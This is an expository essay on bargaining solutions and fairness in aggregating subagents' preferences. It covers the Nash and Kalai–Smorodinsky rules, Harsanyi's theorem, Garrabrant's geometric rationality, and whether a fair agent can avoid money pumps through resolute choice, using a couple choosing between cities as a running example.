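Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose Gail and Hugo have three options. Gail's favorite is worth 1 to her and 0 to Hugo, Hugo's favorite is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, and a compromise is worth 0.75 to each. Without an agreement, both get 0. The Nash rule picks the compromise. If a new option worth 1 to Gail and 0.7 to Hugo becomes available, the rule picks that instead, because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. Hugo is now worse off, even though they have more options and the most either could get is still 1.

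Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. As Kıbrıs explains, it keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom. When new options appear and leave everyone else's best hope unchanged, a subagent must not end up with less. For two subagents, these axioms single out the rule that gives both the same share of their largest possible gain,

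(*x*₁ − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*x*₂ − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂),

where *a* is the most that a subagent could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. With the new option, Gail and Hugo can mix it with his favourite and get about 0.77 each, so both benefit.

If Alice and Bob each measure their gains from their worse city, Alice gets a share *p* of her largest possible gain and Bob gets 1 − *p* of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore chooses *p* = 0.5, as the Nash rule does from the same disagreement point. With a disagreement point of zero, the two rules choose different values of *p*, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives *p* = 3/7, or about 0.43.

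### The worst off, and the toss of a coin

Maximin chooses the option that makes the smallest of the subagents' gains as large as possible:

maximise the minimum of (*x*₁ − *d*₁, *x*₂ − *d*₂, …, *x*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Kıbrıs calls this the egalitarian rule because it equalises gains wherever that is possible without waste. Its characteristic axiom is a stronger form of monotonicity, which requires that nobody loses when the group gets new options. Its other axioms are symmetry, independence from where each utility scale has its zero, and a weak form of efficiency that rules out an option only if another would make everyone better off.

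If we measure from zero, Bob is always worse off, since he gets at most 0.3 and Alice gets at least 0.5. So maximin chooses Boston, with *p* = 0. But maximin isn't scale invariant. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, maximin chooses Atlanta for certain, while the plain sum switches from Atlanta to Boston. A subagent gets more under the sum if its utilities are large numbers, but more under maximin if they are small. Using either rule therefore requires a defensible way to compare Alice's utilities with Bob's.

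A lottery with equal chances avoids the comparison. Each subagent has the same chance that the group will do what it likes best, so Alice and Bob toss a coin and *p* = 0.5. This is the only possible answer if the rule depends only on who prefers which city, and not on the names of the people or the cities. Swapping Alice's preferences with Bob's, and then swapping the names of the cities, returns the couple to their original situation but changes the chance of Atlanta from *p* to 1 − *p*. So *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

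Tossing a coin can be wasteful when there are more than two options. The coin gives Alice an expected 0.75 and Bob 0.2. If the couple discovered a third city worth 0.9 to her and 0.28 to him, they would still have different favourites, but both would do better by moving to the third city than by tossing a coin between their favourites.

| Rule | Chance of Atlanta (*p*) | Alice expects | Bob expects |
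|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Scaled sum, two cities | any | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Nash, disagreement point zero | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Nash, from each one's worse city | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from each one's worse city | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Maximin, from zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Equal chances | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

"Be fair to Alice and Bob" is therefore too vague to be a decision rule, because it is compatible with Atlanta for certain, Boston for certain and several lotteries between them. Someone who claims that fairness protects an agent from Dutch books has to specify which rule they mean, and which disagreement point or ends of the scale it uses.

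If an agent that follows the Nash rule turned out to be safe from some class of bets, fairness might not be the reason. Kıbrıs describes a serial dictatorship, in which one member chooses first and the next only breaks ties, that satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The agent's safety might well come from an axiom that the Nash rule shares with this dictatorship.

### Outcomes, prospects and procedures

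After a coin toss, either Alice or Bob will live in the city they like less. People who call the toss fair are judging it ex ante, before the coin lands, when both have the same chance of getting their favourite. Ex post, after it lands, the result may look no fairer than if one of them had insisted on their own choice. Nash was content with ex ante fairness, and remarked that a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to decide by chance who gains.

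The Nash rule can give different answers depending on which utilities we multiply. Normally we multiply expected utilities, which leads to a lottery with *p* = 0.25. If we multiply the utilities of the outcomes instead, Atlanta scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and Boston scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Boston is then the fairer place to live, and any chance of Atlanta lowers the expected score. A couple who hold the lottery and draw Atlanta will have to decide whether to keep judging fairness by expected utilities or to judge it by the outcomes.

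A procedure can also be fair in itself. A vote in which everyone's vote counts equally is fair in this sense even if the same sibling always loses. Sometimes a fair procedure leads to the same outcome as one of the rules above. Kıbrıs reports that when two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's offer, the outcome approaches the Nash division as they become more patient, although neither has to calculate a product.

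But a rule that is fair when everyone is honest may reward lying. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is √*t*, so the candidate is averse to risk. The Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/3. If the candidate pretends to be indifferent to risk, with utility *t*, the rule sets it at 1/2, so the candidate gains by hiding its risk aversion. Dividing the reported gains fairly therefore doesn't prevent one subagent from exploiting another, unless the subagents can see one another's preferences or have some other reason to tell the truth.

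### Two wishes in one mind

Garrabrant's person who is two-thirds world-saver and one-third game-player shows the same disagreements within one mind. Let *t* be the share of time that goes to saving the world, and let the larger wish have weight 2/3. The weighted sum is

(2/3)*t* + (1/3)(1 − *t*) = 1/3 + *t*/3,

so adding up gives all the time to saving the world, as the larger part first proposed. Maximin would split the time equally. Garrabrant uses a weighted version of the Nash rule, which raises each gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. It maximises *t*^(2/3) × (1 − *t*)^(1/3), and the answer is *t* = 2/3.

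The calculation for five possible worlds also turns on the difference between prospects and outcomes. In world *i*, an hour of work does *i* times as much good as in world 1. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of time spent on saving the world there, so that the total good done is

*S* = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + 3*s*₃ + 4*s*₄ + 5*s*₅.

If the wish to play is a single subagent, it cares only about its total time *G* across the five worlds, and the Nash rule maximises *S*² × *G*. This product is highest when the person plays in worlds 1 and 2 and works in the rest, which gives 12² × 2 = 288. Playing only in world 1 gives 14² × 1 = 196, and playing in worlds 1, 2 and 3 gives 9² × 3 = 243. Playing in two worlds out of five may be fair to the subagent that wants to play, but the person never plays in the other three.

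When Garrabrant divides the player into five, the rule maximises *S*¹⁰ × (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)(1 − *s*₅). Multiplying each factor (1 − *s*ᵢ) by the constant 10*i* doesn't change where the maximum lies. The result is a product of fifteen numbers, ten of them equal to *S*, that always add up to 150. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so each must be 10. The share of time for games, 1 − *s*ᵢ, is therefore 1/*i*, which falls from all of the time in world 1 to a fifth of it in world 5.

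The total time for games rises only from 2 to about 2.28, while the total good done falls from 12 to 10. In exchange, the person gets to play in every world. Garrabrant thinks the wish to play would choose this even before it knew which world it was in. The world-saving wish has no such guarantee and gets no time in world 1. Garrabrant doesn't consider this unfair, because that wish cares about the worlds together and is content to give up the one where its work does the least good. Fairness to the wish to play therefore depends on its outcome in each world, while fairness to the world-saving wish depends on its prospects across all of them.

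## Does a fair agent still maximise expected utility?

Alice and Bob each rank prospects by expected utility, so each of them satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ideally, a fair way of combining their preferences would make the couple satisfy the axioms too, because nobody can money-pump an agent that always maximises the expectation of a single utility function. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, used above to argue for adding utilities, shows that few kinds of fairness allow this.

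### Why unanimity and independence lead to a weighted sum

*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) states the theorem for a group that respects unanimity, where the group and each of its members satisfy the axioms. Respecting unanimity includes being indifferent between two options whenever all members are.

The group's utility for any lottery must then equal

*a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*,

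where *U*ᵢ is member *i*'s expected utility, *b* is a constant and every weight *a*ᵢ is positive. The members all have to assign the same probabilities.

A graph shows why this holds for two members. Each lottery is a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. If two lotteries fall on the same point, Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them, so the couple must be too. The couple's ranking of lotteries is therefore a ranking of points.

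Suppose the couple are indifferent between points X and Y. Independence applies to indifference as well as to preference, so a mixture of X and Y must be as good as X mixed with itself, which is X. The couple are therefore indifferent among all the points on the straight line from X to Y. If we mix both X and Y with a third prospect Z in the same proportion, the line gets shorter and moves towards Z but keeps its direction, and independence requires the couple to be indifferent along the new line too. So their indifference lines are straight and parallel, as they are for a weighted sum. The slope gives the ratio of the weights, and unanimity ensures that the weights are positive.

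The Nash rule has curved indifference lines. With a disagreement point of zero, two points are equally good if their utilities have the same product, so (1, 0.2) ties with (0.2, 1). An even lottery between them gives each partner an expected utility of 0.6, and the product rises from 0.2 to 0.36, so the lottery ranks above both points. The same is true of any lottery between two different points on one of these curves. Independence requires a lottery between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one, so a couple who follow the Nash rule can't satisfy it.

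Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and if two members have identical preferences, their weights aren't unique. Amartya Sen objected that the axioms don't make *U* a measure of how well off someone is. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 may be cautious, or may get little from the second $500, and the axioms don't distinguish between the two explanations. Mongin and Pivato think extra assumptions could give utilities the meaning Harsanyi wanted, but these assumptions need their own defence.

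### Tossing a coin for one present

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that under a weighted sum, a fair lottery is never better than its best outcome. Mark Machina later illustrated the objection with a mother who has one indivisible present and two children, Ivy and Jack. The present is worth 1 to whichever child receives it.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for it | Ivy 1, Jack 0 | Ivy 0, Jack 1 |
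| Give it to Ivy | Ivy 1, Jack 0 | Ivy 1, Jack 0 |

With equal weights, the sum is 1 in every cell, so a mother who maximises it is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the present to Ivy. Diamond thought she should toss the coin because it gives Jack a "fair shake". Changing the weights can't make the toss better than both outright gifts, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities and can't be higher than all of them. If Jack's weight is larger, for example, giving him the present outright beats the toss.

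Harsanyi replied in 1975 that whoever chooses for a group should meet ordinary standards of rationality. As Mongin and Pivato report, Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that chance had already treated the children equally, since each might have been born as the other. After that "great lottery of life", he saw no reason to hold a second one. But Jack knows he is Jack, so it is hard to see why a lottery he has already lost should count as his chance of the present. Grant and colleagues (2010) likewise deny that lotteries over who someone is must follow the same axioms as lotteries over what happens.

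Giving up expected utility doesn't by itself allow the mother to prefer the coin toss. Suppose she considers it equally good for either child to have the present, and accepts that two plans are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. Mongin and Pivato point out that she must then be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a child herself, even if she rejects independence. To prefer the toss, she has to care about each child's chance of getting the present as well as about who ends up with it.

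Wei Dai found the same difficulty in a merger between two AI systems. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a destructive war or convert half each. They would like to hand their resources to a single successor. But if the successor maximises the sum of their utilities, it will put everything into whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. If the two systems know these chances in advance, the one with the less promising goal will refuse to merge.

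Wei Dai concluded that two agents who each satisfy the axioms may be able to agree only on a successor that violates them. A commenter on the example suggested that the systems pool their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor with the winner's goal. That successor would satisfy the axioms, but the two systems, as a pair, would still have preferred a lottery to either of its outcomes. The odds needn't be even, since a system with a 30% chance of winning the war should accept any merger that gives it a somewhat better chance.

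### The couple and the job in California

Garrabrant accepts this conclusion and builds it into his definition of geometric rationality. The definition uses a set of utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and weights for the functions that add up to 1. A lottery's score is the product of its expected utilities under these functions, each raised to the power of the function's weight, as in the weighted Nash rule. An agent is geometrically rational if, for some set of functions and weights, it always prefers the lottery with the higher score. If one function has all the weight, this is ordinary expected utility maximisation, so the definition allows everything that the axioms allow and more.

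With two equally weighted subagents, the score is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so it ranks lotteries exactly as the Nash rule does from a disagreement point of zero. Garrabrant supposes that Alice and Bob have an 80% chance of hearing next week that Bob has the job in California. If he gets it, they will move there. They want to decide now where to go if he doesn't. With the invented utilities from before, their options look like this:

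| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Atlanta with chance 0.25, otherwise Boston | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.15625 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

If there were no chance of California, the couple would prefer Boston to Atlanta. But with an 80% chance of California, they prefer "otherwise Atlanta" to "otherwise Boston". Mixing the same third prospect into both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence. They also prefer the lottery in the third row to either city it might send them to, just as the mother prefers to toss her coin.

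Garrabrant doesn't consider this a mistake. Bob is very likely to get what he wants most, so it is fair for him to give way to Alice if he doesn't get it. Garrabrant calls the preference for fairness "non-local" because what is fair without the job offer depends on what would have happened with it. Even a small chance of California can change the couple's choice. If they have to name a single city in advance, they will name Atlanta whenever that chance is more than one in nine.

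### Weights that change with the problem

In each of these problems, the couple's choice also maximises a weighted sum. Suppose the Nash rule selects a plan that gives Alice *x* and Bob *y*, and that the couple can choose any lottery between plans. Moving a small step from the selected plan towards another one can't raise the product. But for small steps, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors, so this sum can't be positive either. The selected plan must therefore maximise

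(Alice's expected utility)/*x* + (Bob's expected utility)/*y*.

These are called supporting weights. Each subagent's weight is 1 divided by what the fair choice gives it, so a subagent that gets more has a lower weight.

| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Bob's weight ÷ Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta or Boston only | 1/0.625 = 1.6 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 2.5 |
| 80% chance of California | 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 | 1/0.82 ≈ 1.22 | 0.73 |

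Choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 0.5 and lowers Bob's by 0.2, so a weighted sum favours Atlanta if Bob's weight is less than 2.5 times Alice's. When only two cities are available, the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's is exactly 2.5 and the cities tie, which allows the couple to draw lots. When they have a good chance of California, the ratio falls to 0.73 and the sum clearly favours Atlanta. Each decision on its own looks like expected-utility maximisation, but no single pair of weights explains both the strict preference for Boston and the plan to move to Atlanta.

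The weights depend on the couple being able to draw lots. If they had to choose one city, the Nash rule would pick Boston, and the formula would give Alice a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 3.33, only 1.67 times hers. With those weights, the weighted sum would be higher for Atlanta.

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the axioms and rejects the Nash rule because of its strict preference for coin tosses. He calls a bargaining rule rational if it selects the most preferred options under some preference that satisfies the axioms. The scaled sum is rational in this sense if we measure each person's gain from the disagreement point and divide it by the most they could have gained. But Peitler allows a different preference for each bargaining problem, so the reversal in the couple's case can still occur. With two cities, Boston wins by 0.5/1 + 0.3/0.3 = 1.5 to 1.33 for Atlanta. With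 an 80% chance of California, Bob's best prospect rises to 0.86, and "otherwise Atlanta" wins by 0.6/1 + 0.82/0.86 = 1.55 to 1.5. A rule can therefore be rational in Peitler's sense within every problem and still violate independence from one problem to the next.

### Deciding before or after the news

Alice and Bob could also wait for the news about the job before they discuss cities. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which rules make this timing irrelevant. His linearity condition requires each member's expected utility to be the same whether the group decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved. He proves that a rule that satisfies linearity and always makes Pareto-efficient choices must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, the couple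 choose California if they can and Atlanta if they can't, whether they talk before or after the news.

A couple who follow the Nash rule can both lose by waiting. If the job offer arrives before they decide, the rule gives them a 17/18 chance of California and a 1/18 chance of Atlanta, which is worth 0.53 to Alice and 0.95 to Bob. If there is no offer, they draw lots between Atlanta and Boston as before. Overall, this gives Alice an expected utility of 0.55 and Bob 0.81. If they had planned ahead, she would have expected 0.6 and he 0.82. Moving to Atlanta gains Alice 0.5 in either case, but Bob loses 0.9 when the alternative is California and only 0.2 when it is Boston. Planning ahead does better because it can send them to Atlanta when the alternative is Boston, while deciding separately in each case sometimes sends them there when they could have gone to California.

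Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with the weaker condition of concavity, which requires only that nobody loses by deciding early. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity together with efficiency and contraction independence. The Nash rule satisfies the other two conditions but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so in some problems somebody must do better by waiting. Suppose that by applying for the job, Bob has committed the couple to California if the offer comes, so they can only decide what to do if it doesn't. If they wait, Bob expects 0.85 and Alice 0.525, whereas an early decision would give Bob 0.82 and Alice 0.6. Bob therefore has a reason to delay, and a couple who want to be fair would also have to agree on when to decide.

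Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that the two-person rules satisfying linearity and a weak form of efficiency are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way, so equality matters only when options tie on the weighted sum. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives the scaled sum from a weaker version of linearity. The scaled sum violates full linearity because it selects Boston if the couple wait for bad news and Atlanta if they plan for it.

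### Fair prospects and fair results

These problems don't depend on the details of the Nash rule. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that independence conflicts with even a very weak form of ex ante fairness. Suppose I would rather have $8 for myself and $5 for you than $7 for each of us. Now suppose a coin toss gives us either the division I choose or $1,000 for me and nothing for you. Since the toss may leave you with nothing, I choose $7 each. This seems decent, but my preference has reversed in the same way as the couple's, which violates independence. Fudenberg and Levine point out that several leading economic models of fairness can't represent such a choice if we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utility.

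Some people also care about ex post fairness. They would rather toss a coin that gives both of us $1 or both of us nothing than one that gives $1 to one of us and nothing to the other. Each of us has a ½ chance of getting $1 in both cases, so a rule that depends only on each person's expected utility ranks the two tosses equally. The Nash rule, for example, gives both a score of ½ × ½ = ¼.

The kind of fairness a rule reflects depends on the order of the calculation. If the couple multiply their utilities for each outcome before taking the expectation, the product serves as a single utility function and they satisfy independence. California scores 0.5 on this measure, so "otherwise Boston" scores 0.43 and "otherwise Atlanta" 0.42. They prefer Boston with or without a chance of California. But they no longer value a lottery for its fairness, and a mother who used this rule would have no reason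 to toss her coin, since one child gets nothing either way.

This version of fairness can also reject an option that everyone prefers. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses. In the first, one person gets 9 and the other 81, and the coin decides who gets which. In the second, the amounts are 25 and 64. Both people expect 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But the second always leads to a more equal result, so a rule that favours equality can rank it higher. Multiplying the two amounts, for example, gives 1,600 for the second toss and 729 for the first. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum satisfies both independence and unanimity. Multiplying expected utilities breaks independence, and multiplying the utilities of outcomes breaks unanimity.

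A couple who use the second method maximise the expectation of one utility function, so no outsider can money-pump them. They are fair in a recognisable sense, but they will sometimes choose a gamble that both consider worse than the alternative. Fudenberg and Levine show that one can also average the two kinds of fairness, but such a rule still violates independence.

### Putting the fairness into the outcome

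Someone who wants to keep the axioms can reply that the outcomes were described too crudely. For Jack, losing a coin toss may be better than being passed over, so "Ivy has the present after a toss" and "Ivy has the present because her mother chose her" are different outcomes. If the mother values the first more highly, she can prefer the toss without violating independence. The philosopher John Broome is the best-known advocate of this reply. A commenter on Garrabrant's post similarly proposed that Alice and Bob's joint utility be "fact-conditional", so that they could value Atlanta more if Bob had failed to get an offer than if he had never applied.

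The couple's utility for Atlanta would have to depend on how likely the California offer had been, not just on whether it came. If they had to name a single fallback, they would name Boston given a 5% chance of California and Atlanta given an 80% chance. In both cases, no offer has come by the time they move. The description of the outcome would therefore have to include a probability that no longer makes any difference to their lives in Atlanta.

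If we may add anything we like to an outcome, the axioms no longer rule anything out. The professor who preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A could claim that "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" are different contracts. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Independence then rules out some preferences again, but we have to decide on other grounds whether the couple's concern for fairness is rational before we can say whether they have violated it.

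Peitler argues that a public coin toss can be better for both children, because Jack feels better about losing and Ivy feels better about winning. In that case, an expected-utility maximiser has a good reason to prefer it. He then suggests imagining that the mother tosses the coin in secret. If the children will never know, he sees no reason to give up the axioms to justify the toss. He adds that a toss is also a natural way to break ties and to restrain a biased arbitrator.

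These explanations probably account for some of the coin's appeal. But many people would still toss the coin if the present were worth slightly more to Ivy, and someone who used it only to break ties would not. Wei Dai's systems are a harder case, because their utilities depend only on how much of the universe becomes staples or paperclips. Neither system values a fair lottery in itself, so we can't count the fairness as part of the outcome's value to them. They want the lottery because without it one of them would have no chance of getting what it wants and wouldn't agree to merge.

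### Paying the loser

Another commenter argued that Alice and Bob are missing an opportunity. If Bob wants Boston badly enough, he can pay Alice to move there, and both will be better off than in Atlanta. Suppose that an extra $1,000 always adds 0.01 to Alice's utility and 0.002 to Bob's. Moving to Boston instead of Atlanta lowers her utility by 0.5, equivalent to losing $50,000, and raises his by 0.2, equivalent to gaining $100,000. If he pays her $75,000 to move, both are better off.

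They should then choose Boston whenever California isn't available, however likely California was beforehand. The value of money to each of them determines the weights. A dollar is worth five times as much to Alice as to Bob, so they should give a unit of Bob's utility five times the weight of a unit of hers. Boston is the better choice whenever that ratio is above 2.5. They can still argue about how much it is fair for Bob to pay, but fairness no longer affects where they live, and their choice of city satisfies independence. If a dollar were worth the same to both, Alice would pay instead, and they would live in Atlanta.

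Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise a sum and compensate the loser if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. He says he deliberately chose a decision too big for that. A couple who share a bank account may have no separate money to pay each other with, and a large payment would change what each further dollar is worth. Within a single person, the part that wants to play games can't pay money to the part that wants to save the world. It can offer time on another day, but the other part has to trust it to keep that promise.

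If Alice and Bob can't compensate each other, they may plan for Atlanta, then decide that Boston is fairer once they hear that the job has fallen through. An outsider could charge them for the switch. This is the usual money pump against agents that violate independence, although *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, argues that obeying the axiom is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the pump.

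## Can a fair agent avoid the money pump by keeping to its plan?

Suppose Alice and Bob must name a single fallback city before they hear about the job. They follow the Nash rule with a disagreement point of zero, so they choose "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta", which scores 0.492 against 0.43 for "otherwise Boston". Then the job falls through, and a broker offers to move them to Boston for a fee that lowers each partner's utility by 0.01. If they compare only the two cities, Atlanta scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 and Boston, after the fee, scores 0.49 × 0.29 = 0.1421, so they pay.

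They have carried out the policy "California if possible, otherwise Boston minus the fee". Calculated from the start, its expected value is 0.498 for Alice and 0.858 for Bob. Both would have done better by naming Boston in the first place, which would have given Alice an expected 0.5 and Bob 0.86 with no fee.

In this version the broker earns nothing if Bob gets the job. To guarantee a profit, he needs the couple to start with Boston as their fallback, perhaps because they have already reserved a house there. He charges each of them 0.01 to change the fallback to Atlanta, and they accept because 0.59 × 0.81 ≈ 0.478 is more than 0.43. If the job falls through, he charges each of them another 0.01 to change it back to Boston. Compared with refusing both offers, they each lose 0.01 if they go to California and 0.02 if they go to Boston.

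Garrabrant thinks this pump fails because the couple would turn down the offer to leave Atlanta. Whether they would turn it down depends on how they make decisions that are spread over time.

### Three couples and a broker

A *naive* couple choose the best of all the plans open to them and start on it without asking whether they will finish it. In the first version of the pump, the best plan is to name Atlanta and refuse the broker. After the bad news, they choose again from the plans still open to them, and the best one is now to pay for Boston. Gustafsson distinguishes this from *myopic* choice, which treats each decision as if it were the only one the agent would ever make, though a myopic couple also pay the broker.

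A *sophisticated* couple predict their later choices and work backwards. They know that if they name Atlanta, they will pay to switch to Boston. Naming Atlanta therefore means "otherwise Boston minus the fee", which scores 0.427, while naming Boston directly scores 0.43. So they name Boston and the broker gets nothing, but they have given up the policy they consider fairest, which leaves Alice worse off.

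A *resolute* couple name Atlanta, and if the job falls through, they move there. They carry out the policy they chose at the start, even though Boston would come out ahead if they compared the two cities again.

| Couple | Fallback they name | Where they go without the job | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Atlanta | Boston, minus the fee | 0.498 | 0.858 |
| Sophisticated | Boston | Boston | 0.5 | 0.86 |
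| Resolute | Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 |

The sophisticated couple never abandon a plan, so they are what is usually called dynamically consistent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes this point about sophisticated agents in general. Wei Dai replies that such an agent would still turn itself into a different kind of agent before the news arrived, if it could. The sophisticated couple would likewise choose to become the resolute couple, since 0.492 is better than 0.43 by their own rule.

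Foresight also protects them from only some brokers. Gustafsson describes a money pump that makes a sophisticated agent pay at the beginning. Suppose the couple have reserved a house in Atlanta as their fallback. The broker announces that if the job falls through, he will let them exchange the Atlanta house for one in Boston for free. If they each pay him 0.01 now, he will never make that offer.

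The sophisticated couple know that they would accept the exchange, because Boston scores 0.15 and Atlanta 0.10. Without paying the broker, they effectively have "otherwise Boston", which scores 0.43, whereas paying him to go away lets them keep "otherwise Atlanta", which scores 0.478 after the fee. So they pay, and would pay up to about 0.045 each. They lose the fee whether or not Bob gets the job, although they could have kept the same policy for nothing by ignoring the broker twice. Since the broker knew nothing that they didn't, sophistication isn't enough for consistency as defined here, and only the resolute couple have so far avoided the money pump.

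### Why choosing once is enough

The resolute couple's escape doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose an agent has *n* subagents and can choose among a set of feasible policies, each of which settles what to do in every situation that may arise, including how to answer every offer. Write *U*ᵢ(π) for the utility that subagent *i* expects from policy π before any uncertainty is resolved. The agent gives each policy a score,

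*W*(*U*₁(π), *U*₂(π), …, *U*ₙ(π)),

where *W* is any strictly increasing function, meaning that the score rises if one subagent's expected utility rises and nobody else's falls. It picks a policy π* with the highest score and then carries it out.

Suppose that some other feasible policy, π′, is better than π* for every subagent. Since *W* is strictly increasing, π′ has a higher score than π*. But π* has the highest score of any feasible policy, so no such π′ exists. Because the agent carries out π*, it gets the prospects it evaluated at the start, and so it never ends up with a policy that is worse for every subagent than another it could have had.

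This is enough to protect the agent from the broker. Refusing all his offers is one of the feasible policies. If accepting some of them left every subagent worse off whatever happened, refusing them all would give every subagent a higher expected utility and so a higher score. The same reasoning covers a broker who takes money from only one subagent and leaves the others as they were.

The proof relies on efficiency, meaning that *W* never selects a policy when another is better for everyone, and on commitment, meaning that the agent does what the chosen policy prescribes. It doesn't require *W* to treat the subagents equally. If the couple maximised Alice's expected utility plus a millionth of Bob's, they would be just as safe. Bob's weight can be arbitrarily small, but it must be positive, because otherwise a broker could take money from him without lowering the score.

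The Nash product meets the condition as long as every subagent can expect more than zero utility. A fair rule that multiplies the subagents' utilities in each outcome doesn't meet it, because its score doesn't depend only on their expected utilities. Keeping to a plan won't help a couple that uses such a rule, as Mongin and Pivato's example of two coin tosses showed.

Commitment matters here because the Nash rule violates independence. A couple who maximise a sum with fixed weights would still want to carry out their plan after the news, so they need no resolve. The resolute couple can imitate them by keeping the supporting weights of their original plan after the job falls through. Atlanta then scores 1/0.6 + 0.1/0.82 ≈ 1.79 and Boston scores 0.5/0.6 + 0.3/0.82 ≈ 1.20, so they choose Atlanta without having to remember the reasons for their plan. The naive couple are exposed to the money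 pump because they recalculate the weights when the news arrives.

### Reasons to keep to the plan

The resolute couple avoids the money pump, but that doesn't show that they are reasonable. When the job falls through, California is no longer an option, and Bob may fairly ask why it should still influence where they live.

The best-known answer is in Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), which rejects what decision theorists call consequentialism, the rule that one should choose at each point as if the rest of the decision tree had never existed. In his example, a mother has one indivisible present and prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child. If the coin favours Ivy but the mother ignores the toss and judges afresh, she should toss again, and she can never hand over the present. Machina thinks she should give it to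 Ivy, because the risk that the children have already borne still counts.

Edward McClennen named resolute choice and gave its fullest defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Readers disagree about what he meant. According to another comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make commitments to oneself, and sometimes a sensitivity to what was possible earlier. An ability to commit would keep the couple in Atlanta even if they wished they were going to Boston, whereas a sensitivity to what was possible earlier would let them understand their situation in a way that removed the wish.

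Garrabrant has the second in mind. He says the couple are happy to move to Atlanta, and calls this being updateless. After they learn that the job has fallen through, they still take the California cases into account when they choose.

Forum discussions of updatelessness often use an example called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he has worked out that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like throwing away $100, but an updateless agent still pays. Under the same post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes learning, for such an agent, as reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted.

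The example makes a strong case for keeping to a policy without appealing to fairness, but the case is weaker for the couple. The $1,000 depends on what you would do on heads, whereas Bob would get California in four cases out of five even if he had no intention of going to Atlanta in the fifth. His promise gains him nothing unless Alice makes it a condition of moving to California, which she might well do, since she doesn't prefer California to Boston. If she doesn't set that condition, only fairness gives them a reason to keep to the plan, and a subagent that cares only about its own utility will want to reconsider it.

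### Fair chances after the draw

Economists also study the mother's problem, under the names of process fairness (ex ante) and outcome fairness (ex post). *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) uses a game in which a random device divides a pie between a responder and a passive player. The responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the device gives the whole pie to one player, and each is equally likely to get it. Before the draw, the responder may be happy to accept either result, because each player's expected share is half the pie. But if she loses the draw and now looks only at the outcome, she sees that the other player has everything. She loses nothing by rejecting the division, and doing so makes them equal.

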